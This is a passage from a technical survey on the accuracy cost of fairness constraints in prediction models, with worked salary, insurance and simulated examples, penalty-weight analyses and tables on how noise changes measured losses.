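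The spread of the attribute affects only the part of the loss that comes from differences between the groups. As under counterfactual fairness, that part shrinks when one group is small, but the loss from discarding personal variation in the mediator does not. Discarding that variation accounts for half of the loss from blocking both effects when the groups are the same size, and almost three quarters when the minority is 10%.

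The mediator's variance affects the loss only when the indirect path is blocked, but it can then outweigh everything else. In the last row, men have on average only about five weeks more experience than women, which is worth $100 in pay. Blocking the indirect path still adds 1.0025 to the loss, because a linear predictor can remove even this small effect only by not using experience. If the difference were exactly zero, there would be no indirect effect to remove and the predictor could use experience in full. Adjusting experience to remove the average difference between the sexes would add only 0.0025.

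## Whether other variables may take over the blocked influence

An employer who blocks the direct path from sex to salary must still choose the weight on experience. Keeping the true weight adds 1 to the loss. Refitting the line without sex raises the weight to 1.5 and adds only 0.5 to the loss, because experience partly reveals sex.

Edström and colleagues study this choice for continuous attributes such as age. They set one criterion for blocked paths and another for permitted paths, and prove when a predictor can meet both.

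### Criteria for continuous attributes

Plečko and Bareinboim's constraints compare two values of the attribute, which suits sex better than age. Sixty different ages form 1,770 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ages. Edström and colleagues use derivatives instead. Let f be the predictor and let m(x, z, w) be the expected outcome for someone with X = x, Z = z and W = w. If the path X → Y is blocked and the path W → Y is permitted, the criteria are

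blocked path: ∂f/∂x = 0

permitted path: ∂f/∂w = ∂m/∂w

for every combination of inputs. Changing only the attribute must never move the prediction. One more unit of W must move the prediction exactly as much as it moves the expected outcome. Edström and colleagues call these criteria statistical parity in derivatives and predictive parity in derivatives.

On a longer path, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the links. The product must be zero for a blocked path, so one link with a zero derivative is enough. On a permitted path, every link must match the data-generating process.

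The blocked-path criterion is stricter than a condition on averages, because effects of opposite sign on different people cannot cancel. Edström and colleagues prove that if a predictor meets the criterion along every directed path from the attribute, then the attribute has no direct or indirect effect on it in Plečko and Bareinboim's sense, for any two values of the attribute. The result doesn't cover spurious effects. For attributes with a few categories, they still recommend comparing values.

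### The four-variable example

Edström and colleagues test the criteria on a simulated model. In the equations below, U, ε_X, ε_Z and ε_W are independent standard normal variables, and ε_Y is normal noise with variance σ².

X = U + ε_X

Z = U + ε_Z

W = X + ε_W

Y = −X + Z + W + ε_Y

X is the protected attribute, and only its direct path to Y is blocked. The background factor U makes X and Z correlated, and X influences W. The variances are Var X = 2, Var Z = 2 and Var W = 3, and the covariances are Cov(X, Z) = 1, Cov(X, W) = 2 and Cov(Z, W) = 1. The predictable part of the outcome, −X + Z + W, has a variance of 3.

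An effect-preserving predictor must keep a weight of 1 on both Z and W. Only its constant term remains free, and the best value for that is zero because every variable has mean zero. The predictor Z + W differs from the expected outcome by exactly X, so its excess loss is Var X = 2.0.

A re-fitted predictor may be any function of Z and W. The best one replaces X with the best guess of X from Z and W. With normal variables this guess has the form bZ + dW, and the coefficients solve

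2b + d = 1

b + 3d = 2

so b = 0.2 and d = 0.6. The guess explains 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4 of X's variance of 2 and leaves 0.6 unexplained. Putting the guess in place of X gives

−(0.2Z + 0.6W) + Z + W = 0.8Z + 0.4W

This predictor is wrong only by the part of X that cannot be predicted from Z and W, so its excess loss is 0.6. No function of Z and W has a smaller loss.

Edström and colleagues observed the same shift in neural networks. When they heavily penalised only the direct influence of X, the weight on X went from −1 to 0 and the weights on Z and W each fell from about 1 to about 0.5. In the calculation, both weights also fall, but unequally, by 0.2 for Z and 0.6 for W in an exact fit. A predictor with weights of exactly 0.5 would have an excess loss of 0.75, so the networks may have stopped somewhat short of the best fit.

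### Why guessing the attribute lowers the loss

In a linear model, the effect-preserving predictor's excess loss is α² Var X, where α is the direct effect. Re-fitting multiplies this by the share of X's variance that the other inputs leave unexplained. That share is 0.3 in the four-variable example and 0.5 in the salary example.

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula for the excess loss of a model without the protected attribute. This loss equals the variance of the full model's prediction among people with the same permitted inputs, averaged over all such groups. If the permitted inputs identify the attribute exactly, the variance is zero. Deleting the attribute then leaves the loss unchanged, because everyone gets the same prediction as before.

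Their example uses invented health insurance data in which 589 policyholders make 112 claims. Women claim more often than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. The table gives the claims per policyholder.

| | Women | Men | Sex ignored | Sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |
| Added by smoking | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.016 |

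An insurer that ignores sex charges smokers for 0.053 more claims than non-smokers. That is twice what smoking adds for women and seven times what it adds for men. The rest of the surcharge arises because most smokers are women.

The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. If most smokers were men, ignoring sex would make smoking look less costly than it is. Similarly, in the four-variable example, people with a high W tend to have a high X, which directly lowers the outcome, so the re-fitted weight on W falls from 1 to 0.4. If someone's W is one unit higher because of ε_W, which is unrelated to X, their predicted outcome rises by only 0.4 units, although their actual outcome rises by a full unit.

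Auditors can use the change in weights to measure how far a variable stands in for the attribute. *What is Proxy Discrimination? (2022)* describes this approach and a weakness in it. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, may give two nearly identical variables a weight of 0.5 each when it has both, but a weight of 1 to either variable when it has only that one. The audit then finds that the remaining variable is a proxy for whichever one the auditor removed.

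### Replacing the attribute with its average

The last column of the table shows Lindholm and colleagues' remedy. The insurer first fits a model that includes sex. For each combination of permitted inputs, it then averages the model's predictions for women and men, weighting them by their shares of all policyholders:

h(w) = Σ_x m(w, x) · P(X = x)

A model fitted without sex uses the same sum with P(X = x | W = w), the share of each sex among people with the same permitted inputs. Information about sex enters the prediction through this conditional probability, and the remedy removes it. With the remedy, the surcharge for smoking becomes 0.016, the average of what smoking adds for women and for men. The excess loss, measured by the squared distance from the sex-specific claim rates, is then 43% larger than when the insurer ignores sex.

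The method gives W + 1 in the salary example and Z + W in the four-variable example, which is the effect-preserving predictor in both cases. Edström and colleagues use a simpler version that sets X to its mean. The two versions give the same predictor only when the prediction is linear in X. If X entered the outcome as X² instead of −X, the excess loss would be 8 from averaging over X and 12 from setting X to its mean.

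Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had already proposed essentially the same procedure, according to Lindholm and colleagues. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, developed a version for yes-or-no decisions. They train on all variables, fix the protected attribute at one value for everyone, and then move the decision threshold to where accuracy is highest.

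All these methods need the protected attribute in the training data, but a re-fitted predictor does not. Insurers rarely hold records of religion or sexual orientation, and customers may object to being asked. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes (2025)* proposes ways to estimate the averaged prices when the insurer sees the attribute only after a privacy mechanism has altered it.

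The averaged predictions can also add up to the wrong total, which in the smoking example is 110.77 claims instead of 112. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average instead of their actual share of 44.8%. No correction is needed if the attribute's contribution is simply added to that of the other inputs.

Blocking one of two opposing effects can make predictions more closely related to the attribute, as in the salary example with α = −1. In the four-variable example, the unconstrained prediction rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of X, the re-fitted prediction by 0.8, and the effect-preserving prediction by 1.5.

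Ghili and colleagues argue that this can be the right result. In their invented admissions data, a college rejects a member of the protected group and admits an otherwise identical applicant from the other group. The protected group still has the higher admission rate, 3/4 against 1/2, because its test scores are better. Removing the direct effect should widen this gap, whereas equalising admission rates would take places from the group that already faces discrimination.

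### When both criteria can hold

A predictor can meet both criteria only under a condition on the data-generating process. Edström and colleagues' theorem concerns a blocked path X → Y and a permitted path W → Y. A predictor that meets both criteria exists if and only if

∂²m/∂w∂x = 0

everywhere. In other words, the effect of W on the expected outcome must not depend on X.

The proof is short. Suppose a predictor f meets both criteria. Since ∂f/∂x = 0, f does not depend on x, and so ∂f/∂w does not depend on x either. The permitted-path criterion makes ∂f/∂w equal to ∂m/∂w, which therefore cannot depend on x, and this is the condition. Conversely, if the condition holds, the expected outcome splits into two parts,

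m(x, z, w) = g(w, z) + h(x, z)

Fixing x at any value c in the second part gives the predictor g(w, z) + h(c, z), which does not depend on x and has the true derivative with respect to w.

If Z → Y is also a permitted path, the effect of Z must not depend on X either. The expected outcome then has the form g(w, z) + h(x), where W and Z may still interact. The best effect-preserving predictor is g(w, z) plus the average of h(X), and its excess loss is the variance of h(X). In the four-variable example, h(X) = −X, so the excess loss is the 2.0 found above.

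The smoking data do not meet the corresponding condition for categories, because smoking adds more claims for women than for men. Prices that ignore sex cannot match both effects, so the surcharge of 0.016 is a compromise between them.

Ghili and colleagues reach a related condition from a weaker requirement. They ask only that a classifier keep the order in which the unconstrained model ranks people within each group. They prove that a classifier can keep this order strictly, and treat people alike whatever their group, only if the unconstrained model combines the other variables into a single score that ranks people the same way in every group. If the expected outcome is e^(x+w), for example, the effect of W depends on X, so no predictor meets both derivative criteria. But a higher W always means a higher outcome, so a classifier can still keep the ranking.

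### The product version

To see what happens when the condition fails, Edström and colleagues keep the equations for X, Z and W but change the outcome to

Y = X · Z · W + ε_Y

The effect of W on the expected outcome is now XZ. For someone with Z = 1, one more unit of W adds 1 to the expected outcome if X = 1 and subtracts 1 if X = −1. A predictor that cannot use X cannot reproduce this difference.

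The variance of XZW is 12 + 26 + 16 = 54, from the formula for jointly normal variables with mean zero. The 12 is the product of the three variances. The 26 is 2 × (2 + 8 + 3), where each number in parentheses is one variable's variance times the squared covariance of the other two. The 16 is eight times the product of the three covariances.

The best predictor without X again replaces X with its best guess from Z and W, which gives ZW(0.2Z + 0.6W). The remaining error is ZW times the unexplained part of X, which has a variance of 0.6. The average of Z²W² is 8, so the excess loss is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The predictor keeps 91% of the predictable variance.

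Setting X to its mean of zero makes every prediction zero, so the excess loss is 54, the same as for a constant prediction. Averaging the predictions over the distribution of X gives the same result, because XZW is linear in X.

| Predictor | Y = −X + Z + W + noise | Excess loss | Y = XZW + noise | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −X + Z + W | 0 | XZW | 0 |
| Re-fitted without X | 0.8Z + 0.4W | 0.6 | ZW(0.2Z + 0.6W) | 4.8 |
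| X set to its mean | Z + W | 2.0 | 0 | 54 |
| Constant | 0 | 3 | 0 | 54 |

In the sum, Z and W have their own effects, which remain after X is removed. In the product, X determines the size and sign of their effects, which cancel completely over the population only because X has mean zero. If the outcome were (X + 3)ZW plus noise, replacing X with its mean would give 3ZW. The excess loss would still be 54, but the predictable variance would be 117, so the predictor would keep more than half of that variance.

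The re-fitted predictor keeps its accuracy by distorting the permitted effects. Among people with Z = 1 and W = 1, the true effect of another unit of W is X, which averages 0.8. The re-fitted prediction rises with W at a rate of 1.4, and the extra 0.6 arises because a higher W also raises the guess of X.

In Edström and colleagues' experiments with the product version, networks with a strong penalty on the direct influence of X predicted poorly, as did networks with X set to its mean. No predictor without X can have a loss below 4.8, so any loss above that in the penalised networks would have come from training. Edström and colleagues' own method, fair tuning, accepts some violation of each criterion when the two conflict.

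### Blocking a path further upstream

A blocked path that runs through other variables allows another solution. Edström and colleagues show that it is enough for one variable on the path, other than the attribute itself, to meet the condition. The developer predicts that variable without the blocked influence and uses the prediction in place of the real value.

In their illustration, both X and Z influence W, and Y depends on X and on the product of W and Z. The direct path and the path through W are blocked for X, while every path from Z is permitted. With all coefficients equal to 1, the equations are

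W = X + Z + ε_W

Y = X + WZ + ε_Y

W and Z interact in the outcome, so a predictor that uses W directly cannot meet the criteria. X and Z do not interact in the equation for W, so the developer can replace W with Z, the part of W that comes from the permitted source, and predict Z × Z + 1, where 1 is the best constant.

The excess loss is 9 out of a predictable variance of 25. The direct effect of X accounts for 2 and its influence through W for 5. The other 2 come from ε_W, which is unrelated to X but is lost along with the real value of W.

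The method must predict W from a permitted variable. In the four-variable example, W depends only on X and noise, so the replacement for W would be a constant. In the product version, the blocked path has no intermediate variable to replace.

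## How the loss grows with the penalty weight

In the four-variable example, completely removing the direct effect causes a loss of 0.6 if the weights on Z and W can change to compensate, and 2.0 if they must stay fixed. Training with a penalty removes more of the effect as the penalty weight λ increases, so the loss starts at zero and rises with λ. How it rises depends on the form of the penalty.

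### Two ways to write the penalty

In Edström and colleagues' fair tuning, the developer first trains an unconstrained model, f_U, then makes a copy, f, and trains the copy further. For the four-variable example, the copy minimises

average of (f − f_U)² + λ_B · |∂f/∂x| + λ_P · (|∂f/∂z − ∂f_U/∂z| + |∂f/∂w − ∂f_U/∂w|)

where the derivative terms are also averages over the data. Here λ_B is the weight for the blocked path and λ_P the weight for the permitted paths.

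The first term compares the copy with the unconstrained model f_U instead of the recorded outcomes. With unlimited data and a perfect f_U, this only removes the constant σ² from the loss. With limited data, it stops the copy from fitting the noise in the outcomes, so the developer can reuse all the data for tuning. But any mistake in f_U becomes part of the target.

Plečko and Bareinboim train against the outcomes themselves and penalise squared deviations of average effects:

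prediction loss + λ · Σ (effect on the prediction − required effect)²

The sum has one term for the direct effect, one for the indirect effect and one for the spurious effect in each of the two groups. The required effects are the same as for the S-fair predictor. Because the penalty uses averages, opposite effects on different people can cancel, which cannot happen in fair tuning.

### Loss curves for the four-variable example

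Suppose first that λ_P is zero, so that the weights on Z and W are free. If the model removes a share q of the direct effect, its weight on X goes from −1 to −(1 − q). The best it can do with Z and W leaves a loss of 0.6q². The absolute-value penalty adds λ(1 − q), so the model minimises

0.6q² + λ(1 − q)

The derivative is zero at q = λ/1.2. At λ = 1.2, q reaches 1 and nothing is left to remove, so q = min(1, λ/1.2) and the loss stays at 0.6 for any larger λ.

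If the weights on Z and W must stay at 1, the quantity to minimise is 2q² + λ(1 − q), which gives q = min(1, λ/4). With a squared penalty and free weights, it is 0.6q² + λ(1 − q)², which gives q = λ/(0.6 + λ), a share that never reaches 1.

| λ | Re-fitted, absolute penalty: share removed | Excess loss | Effect-preserving, absolute penalty: share removed | Excess loss | Re-fitted, squared penalty: share removed | Excess loss |
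|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.10 | 12.5% | 0.03 | 45% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.42 | 25% | 0.13 | 63% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.50 | 77% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 | 100% | 2.00 | 87% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.60 | 100% | 2.00 | 94% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.60 | 100% | 2.00 | 99.4% | 0.59 |

Under the absolute penalty, removing each further unit of the effect lowers the penalty by λ, even when almost nothing is left. Under the squared penalty, the reduction shrinks with the remaining effect, and at some point it becomes smaller than the added prediction loss. Removing 99% of the effect with the squared penalty takes λ = 59.4.

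Comparing two methods at the same λ can therefore be misleading. At λ = 1, the effect-preserving predictor has less than a third of the re-fitted predictor's loss, but only because it has removed less of the effect. Its loss overtakes the re-fitted predictor's at a λ of about 2.2 and is still higher once the effect is fully removed.

The λ needed to remove a given share of the direct effect also depends on the problem. Let α be the direct effect and V the variance of X that the other inputs leave unexplained. With re-fitting, the absolute penalty removes a share λ/(2V|α|) of the direct effect, up to 1, and the squared penalty removes λ/(V + λ). The absolute penalty therefore needs a larger λ when the direct effect is stronger, but the squared penalty does not. Switching the outcome from thousands of dollars to dollars would multiply the λ that the absolute penalty needs by 1,000, so a value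 such as λ = 10 is hard to interpret without the units and the form of the penalty.

The effect-preserving column holds the weights on Z and W fixed, while fair tuning only penalises changes to them. In this example, the best weights on Z and W stay at exactly 1 for every value of λ_B if λ_P is at least as large as λ_B. If λ_P is smaller, the best weight on W moves towards its re-fitted value. The threshold for λ_P/λ_B is the slope of W on X, which is 1 here because W is X plus noise.

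In the product version of the example, where the outcome is XZW plus noise, the loss curve has no flat part. With free weights, the penalty removes a share λ/(1.2|ZW|) of the direct influence for each person, up to a maximum of 1. The influence disappears at λ = 1.2 for someone with ZW = 1, but only at λ = 6 for someone with ZW = 5. Since ZW has no upper limit, no finite λ removes the influence for everybody, and the loss keeps rising towards 4.8.

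### Searching for the right weight

Plečko and Bareinboim choose the penalty weight λ by binary search. They start with an interval from zero to a large number and train a network with λ at the midpoint. They test on separate evaluation data whether each effect on the predictions equals its required value. If any test rejects, λ is too small and the search moves to the upper half of the interval. Otherwise it moves to the lower half, in case a smaller λ would also pass. The result is approximately the smallest λ at which no test detects a violation.

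Passing a test for a direct effect does not show that the effect is zero, because the size of effect the test can detect depends on the amount of evaluation data. Take the salary predictor c + aX + W with the penalty λa², for which a = 2/(1 + 4λ). Suppose λ is raised until the test passes, and the test estimates the direct effect with a standard error of $200 and rejects above 1.96 standard errors. The search stops at λ ≈ 1, where the effect is $392 and the excess loss is 0.65. With a hundred times as many evaluation records, the standard error falls to $20, and the search continues to λ ≈ 12.5, where the effect is $39 and the excess loss is 0.96. The measured excess loss is about half again as large, although the population and the constraint are the same.

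Bisection also assumes that a larger λ never increases the violation. This holds for exact minimisers, but training a network involves chance, so a run at one midpoint can meet the constraint by luck and send the search into the wrong half of the interval.

### Half the unfairness for a quarter of the cost

In every entry in the table above, removing a share q of the effect increases the loss by q² times as much as removing all of it. The explanation does not involve λ. Suppose we average the outputs of the unconstrained predictor, which is the conditional mean, and the best fair predictor, with weights 1 − q and q. This shrinks the gap in predictions that the constraint targets to 1 − q of its original size. The averaged predictor lies a fraction q of the way from the conditional mean to the fair predictor, so its excess squared error is q² times the fair predictor's.

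Setting q = 1/2 removes half the unfairness and adds a quarter of the excess loss of full fairness. In the salary example under counterfactual fairness, the equal mixture changes the predictions for the woman with three years of experience and her male counterfactual from 3 and 7 to 4 and 6. This halves the gap from 4 to 2, with an excess loss of 1, compared with 4 for closing the gap completely. Removing the first tenth of the unfairness adds 1% of the excess loss of full fairness, while removing the last tenth adds 19%.

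The rule is exact only for squared error with a perfect unconstrained model, but cross-entropy behaves similarly. For the employer who hires 80% of men and 40% of women, the fair prediction, 60% for everyone, adds 0.086 to the cross-entropy. Predicting 70% for men and 50% for women adds 0.023, which is 27% of that increase.

A practical drawback of a mixture is that it needs the protected attribute for every prediction, even if the fair model does not, because one of its parts is the unconstrained model. Where the law forbids any direct use of the attribute, the mixture is no more acceptable than the unconstrained model.

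Zhou and colleagues tested mixing on simulated law-school data, where the task was to predict first-year grades. They trained a generative model on real records of law students and used it to produce new students, each with a known counterfactual of the other gender. The prediction methods had to estimate the counterfactuals themselves. Zhou and colleagues used the true ones only to measure unfairness, as the average absolute difference between the predictions for a student and for their counterfactual.

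They mixed each of several fair predictors with the unconstrained network in varying proportions and plotted error against unfairness, averaging over five runs. One of these predictors averages the outputs for a student and the student's counterfactual, using a network trained on both the original records and estimated counterfactual copies. It had the lowest error at full fairness, and its mixtures had the lowest error at every other level of unfairness. The q² rule predicts this, because the cost of each mixture scales with the cost of the fair model in it.

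### Measured effects of the penalty

Researchers began penalizing counterfactual unfairness before there was a theory of how such penalties affect accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite three papers from 2019 to 2021 that added a penalty term to the training loss, and note that these methods have no formal guarantees and often leave considerable bias. Later work measured both prediction loss and fairness violation, showing how a given penalty affected each.

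Edström and colleagues ran the most systematic sweep, a simulation with the penalty weight λ set to 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times the noise variance. They trained networks on 500 simulated datasets for each of six noise levels. On 1,000 test records per dataset, they measured the prediction loss, the remaining influence along the blocked path and the distortion along the permitted paths. Stronger penalties raised the prediction loss throughout.

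In the four-variable example, networks with a penalty on the blocked path alone predicted better than networks with both penalties, as the curves suggest by leveling off at 0.6 and 2.0 respectively. In the product version, networks with both penalties predicted better. There the penalty on the permitted paths keeps the model close to the unconstrained one, which preserves accuracy but leaves more of the blocked influence in place. Raising both weights from 1 to 100 times the noise variance reduced both violations in the four-variable example but only the blocked influence in the product version.

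Edström and colleagues also ran a finer sweep, without noise, of 1,024 combinations of the two weights. They plotted the two violations against each other and left out the prediction loss. The best combinations bring both violations close to zero in the four-variable example but not in the product version.

Two insurance studies applied penalties to real or realistic records. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, penalise a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each input draws on each of the others. For every record, they swap the sensitive attribute for each of its other possible values and penalise the squared change in the attention paid to that attribute. In preliminary experiments, they penalised changes in the predictions directly, which made the predictions fair but much less accurate.

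These comparisons change only the sensitive attribute and hold fixed everything it might influence. Dong and Quan call the result counterfactual fairness, but their method blocks only the direct causal path and lets the model rely on its other inputs instead.

The experiments apply the penalty to the standard FT-Transformer and to FCorrTransformer, the paper's own smaller design, in which the sensitive attribute can affect predictions only through the attention weights. The first dataset has a million synthetic bank-account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent, with age as the sensitive attribute. The second has 235,636 business liability policies, with a business credit score as the sensitive attribute. In the table, AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random fraudulent application above a random honest one, and "shift" measures how far predictions move when only the sensitive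 attribute changes. All figures are for test data.

| Model | Fraud: AUROC | Fraud: shift | Claims: root mean squared error | Claims: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.8955 | 0.0796 | 3,311.66 | 187.49 |
| FT-Transformer with penalty | 0.8945 | 0.0647 | 3,311.97 | 55.97 |
| FCorrTransformer | 0.8925 | 0.0734 | 3,306.11 | 92.76 |
| FCorrTransformer with penalty | 0.8910 | 0.0000 | 3,310.45 | 0.00 |

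On the fraud data, the penalty removed the whole shift in the smaller model and lowered its AUROC by 0.0015. Switching from the FT-Transformer to the smaller model had already lowered AUROC by 0.0030, so the total loss was 0.0045, three times the loss from the penalty alone. On the claims data, the smaller model was the more accurate of the two, and the penalty raised its error by only 0.13%. That figure understates the penalty's effect, because fewer than 1% of policies had a claim and no model could predict much of the variation. The score for how well the model ranks policies by risk fell further, from 0.54 to 0.50.

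These results give two points on the curve, λ = 0 and one chosen value. Dong and Quan divided the prediction loss by the penalty on the first batch of training data, then set λ to 10 raised to the whole-number part of that ratio. Under this rule, λ jumps from 100,000 to 1,000,000 when the ratio rises from 5.9 to 6. For claims of around 27,500 each, a loss in squared currency units would make λ too large for a computer to represent. They may have rescaled the claims or used the ratio's order of magnitude, but a reader could not reproduce λ from the printed rule.

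*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) uses two motor insurance datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. One of its models is a network with shared lower layers and two outputs. The first predicts the claim cost from the policyholder's real record, and the second predicts it from a counterfactual record of the other gender. The loss is the squared error of the first output plus λ times the squared difference between the two outputs.

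They chose λ by five-fold cross-validation and report that the median effect of gender on the predicted cost came close to zero. The network's accuracy was between those of a boosted-tree model and a simpler linear one. But the gender effect varied more across policyholders than with the best of their other methods, so for some people it was larger than the median suggests.

The form of the penalty may explain part of this. The second output appears only in the penalty, so it can learn to copy the first without making the first any fairer. In the salary example, if the first output is the unconstrained 2X + W, a second output of W′ − 6X′ + 4, where X′ and W′ are the counterfactual values, equals it for everyone. Both give 3 for the woman with three years of experience and 7 for the man with five. The penalty is then zero at any λ, but the first output still differs by 4 between a person and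 their counterfactual. Using the same output for both records would prevent this.

### When no weight gives the best trade-off

Changing λ traces all the best trade-offs only if the curve of loss against violation is convex. Suppose a developer can choose among three models. Model A has a violation of 1 and an excess loss of 0, model B has 0.5 and 0.6, and model C has 0 and 1. If the rules allow a violation of up to 0.5, B is the best choice. But no λ selects it, because B beats A only if λ is above 1.2 and beats C only if λ is below 0.8. As λ passes 1, the choice jumps from A to C.

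Boonen and colleagues raise this problem for weighted sums in general and add that results depend on how the developer scales each criterion. Some criteria are also not differentiable, so ordinary gradient training cannot be used. Boonen and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate models, retains those that no other candidate beats on every criterion, and recombines and alters them to produce new candidates.

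On the larger dataset, which has 100,000 policies, the selected model combined two simpler models. Its root mean squared error was 462.71, compared with 462.90 and 465.78 for the simpler models and 459.10 for a model that used gender freely. Its median gender effect was −1.04, compared with 0.10 and −6.17 for the simpler models. The developer still needs weights to pick one model from the final population, and Boonen and colleagues gave counterfactual fairness a weight of 0.1 and each of the three other criteria 0.3.

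Mixing is a simpler solution when both the loss and the violation are convex, meaning that a mixture never does worse than the weighted average of its parts. An equal mixture of A and C then has a loss and a violation of at most 0.5 each, which is better than B.

Generali Lince and colleagues build this into the problem itself. Their relaxed constraint replaces the price λ with a limit: the unfairness may be at most a share r of the unconstrained predictor's. They prove that the best predictor under this limit is

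√r · (unconstrained predictor) + (1 − √r) · (best fair predictor)

and that it costs (1 − √r)² of the full price. No other predictor with the same unfairness has a smaller loss. The square root appears because they measure unfairness as a squared distance between the groups' predictions. The last column applies the formula to the salary example, where full counterfactual fairness costs 4.

| Share of squared unfairness allowed (r) | Weight on the unconstrained predictor | Share of the full cost | Excess loss, salary example |
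|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 8.6% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 47% | 1.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 81% | 3.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 4 |

Halving the squared measure causes under 9% of the accuracy loss from removing the gap entirely, while halving the gap itself (r = 0.25) causes 25%. A claim that a method "halves unfairness" is therefore ambiguous, because the accuracy loss differs by a factor of almost three between the two meanings.

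The developer can change r without retraining, since both predictors stay the same. But when the predictors are estimated, the proven bound is looser than the formula. It guarantees only that the mixture's error is at most the weighted average of the two predictors' errors, so an equal mixture may incur half of the full increase in error.

Generali Lince and colleagues also give a rule for choosing r, the weight on the unconstrained predictor, that keeps the true unfairness within a fixed budget with high probability. The rule subtracts an allowance for estimation error from the budget, then divides the result by twice the estimated unfairness of the unconstrained predictor. This is cautious. Even with a negligible allowance, a budget of half the original unfairness gives an r of 0.25. The mixture then keeps only a sixteenth of the unfairness but has 56% of the full accuracy loss, when 8.6%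 would have been enough to meet the budget.

The allowance is rarely negligible. It shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, apart from a logarithmic factor, and has a large constant factor. For two groups, predictions between −1 and 1, and distributions that change moderately with ability (a smoothness constant of 1), it takes about 2.6 million records for the allowance to fall below 1, which the unfairness cannot exceed in that setting. With fewer records, the rule falls back on the fully fair predictor, and a developer who wants a compromise has to set r by hand.

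## How noise changes the cost

The noise variance σ² appears in none of the formulas for excess squared loss. Yet in the simulation by Edström and colleagues, every network's prediction loss rose with σ², even after they subtracted σ² from the loss. This is partly because estimation error grows with noise, and partly because the penalty weight in that simulation also grew with noise. Some accuracy measures also make the same excess loss look small when the outcome is noisy.

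### Squared error and the share of variance explained

Noise adds σ² to the mean squared error of both the constrained and the unconstrained predictor, so it cancels in the difference. This holds even if some people's outcomes are noisier than others'. In the four-variable example, the population excess loss is 0.6 for the re-fitted predictor and 2.0 for the effect-preserving predictor at any σ².

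The share of variance explained, R², does depend on σ², because noise adds to the total variance of the outcome. The predictable part has a variance of 3, so the total is 3 + σ², of which the three predictors explain 3, 2.4 and 1.

| Noise variance σ² | Signal-to-noise ratio | Unconstrained R² | Re-fitted R² | Effect-preserving R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no noise | 100% | 80% | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 60% | 25% |
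| 4 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 34.3% | 14.3% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 25% | 20% | 8.3% |
| 16 | 0.19 | 15.8% | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 0.12 | 10.7% | 8.6% | 3.6% |

Re-fitting lowers R² by 20 percentage points without noise but by only 2.1 points at σ² = 25. For the effect-preserving predictor, the drop shrinks from 67 points to 7. In every row, though, the re-fitted predictor loses a fifth of the predictable variance and the effect-preserving predictor loses two thirds, so the drop in points understates the relative loss when outcomes are noisy. Dividing the constrained predictor's R² by the unconstrained predictor's gives the share of predictable variance it keeps, even if σ² is unknown. For re-fitting, this share is about 0.8 in both of these cases: 60/75 and 8.6/10.7.

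Percentage increases in error have the same weakness because they depend on the noise level. Re-fitting raises the root mean squared error by 26% at σ² = 1 but by only 1.2% at σ² = 25. The percentage grows without limit as σ² approaches zero, and the simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues is close to this noise-free case.

Noise also makes the excess loss harder to measure. On one test record, the squared errors of the re-fitted and unconstrained predictors differ by δ² + 2δε, where δ is the gap between the two predictions and ε is the noise in the outcome. The second term averages to zero, but its variance is 4 × 0.6 × σ². Estimating the excess loss of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.06 takes about 870 test records at σ² = 1 and about 17,000 at σ² = 25.

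### Yes-or-no outcomes and cross-entropy

By contrast, the excess loss for cross-entropy falls as outcomes become noisier. The conditional mutual information in the formula of Zhou and colleagues is easy to calculate when everyone has the same background U and the two groups are equally large. Suppose the outcome occurs for 90% of one group and 10% of the other. The unconstrained model predicts these rates, giving a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits. (One bit is 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used for cross-entropy so far.) The fair model must predict 50% for everyone, which gives 1 bit, so the constraint adds 0.53 bits of excess loss.

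If the rates are 60% and 40%, the unconstrained model's cross-entropy is already 0.97 bits, and the constraint adds only 0.03 bits. Recording errors could turn the first case into this one. If clerks record the wrong outcome for a random 37.5% of people, a true rate of 90% appears as 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 60%, and a true rate of 10% appears as 40%.

| Cost of the constraint | Rates 90% and 10% | Rates 60% and 40% | Ratio |
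|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, in bits | 0.53 | 0.03 | 18 |
| Squared error of the predicted probability | 0.16 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Correct classifications, in percentage points | 40 | 10 | 4 |

Noise also reduces the squared error that the constraint adds in this example, because random errors in a yes-or-no record pull both groups' rates towards 50% and narrow the gap that the constraint removes. The gap shrinks from 80 points to 20, so the added squared error falls by a factor of 16. In the four-variable example, σ² cancelled because zero-mean noise added to a numerical outcome doesn't change its conditional mean.

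Excess cross-entropy falls slightly further because it also depends on how predictable the outcome is. For small gaps, it is roughly the excess squared error divided by twice the variance of the outcome, in natural-logarithm units. For rates of 60% and 40%, this gives 0.01/(2 × 0.25) = 0.02, or 0.03 bits. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is largest when the rate is 50%, so removing the same gap raises cross-entropy more when the rates are near 0% or 100%. Rates of 20% and 0% also differ by 20 points, but removing that gap raises cross-entropy by 0.11 bits, nearly four times as much.

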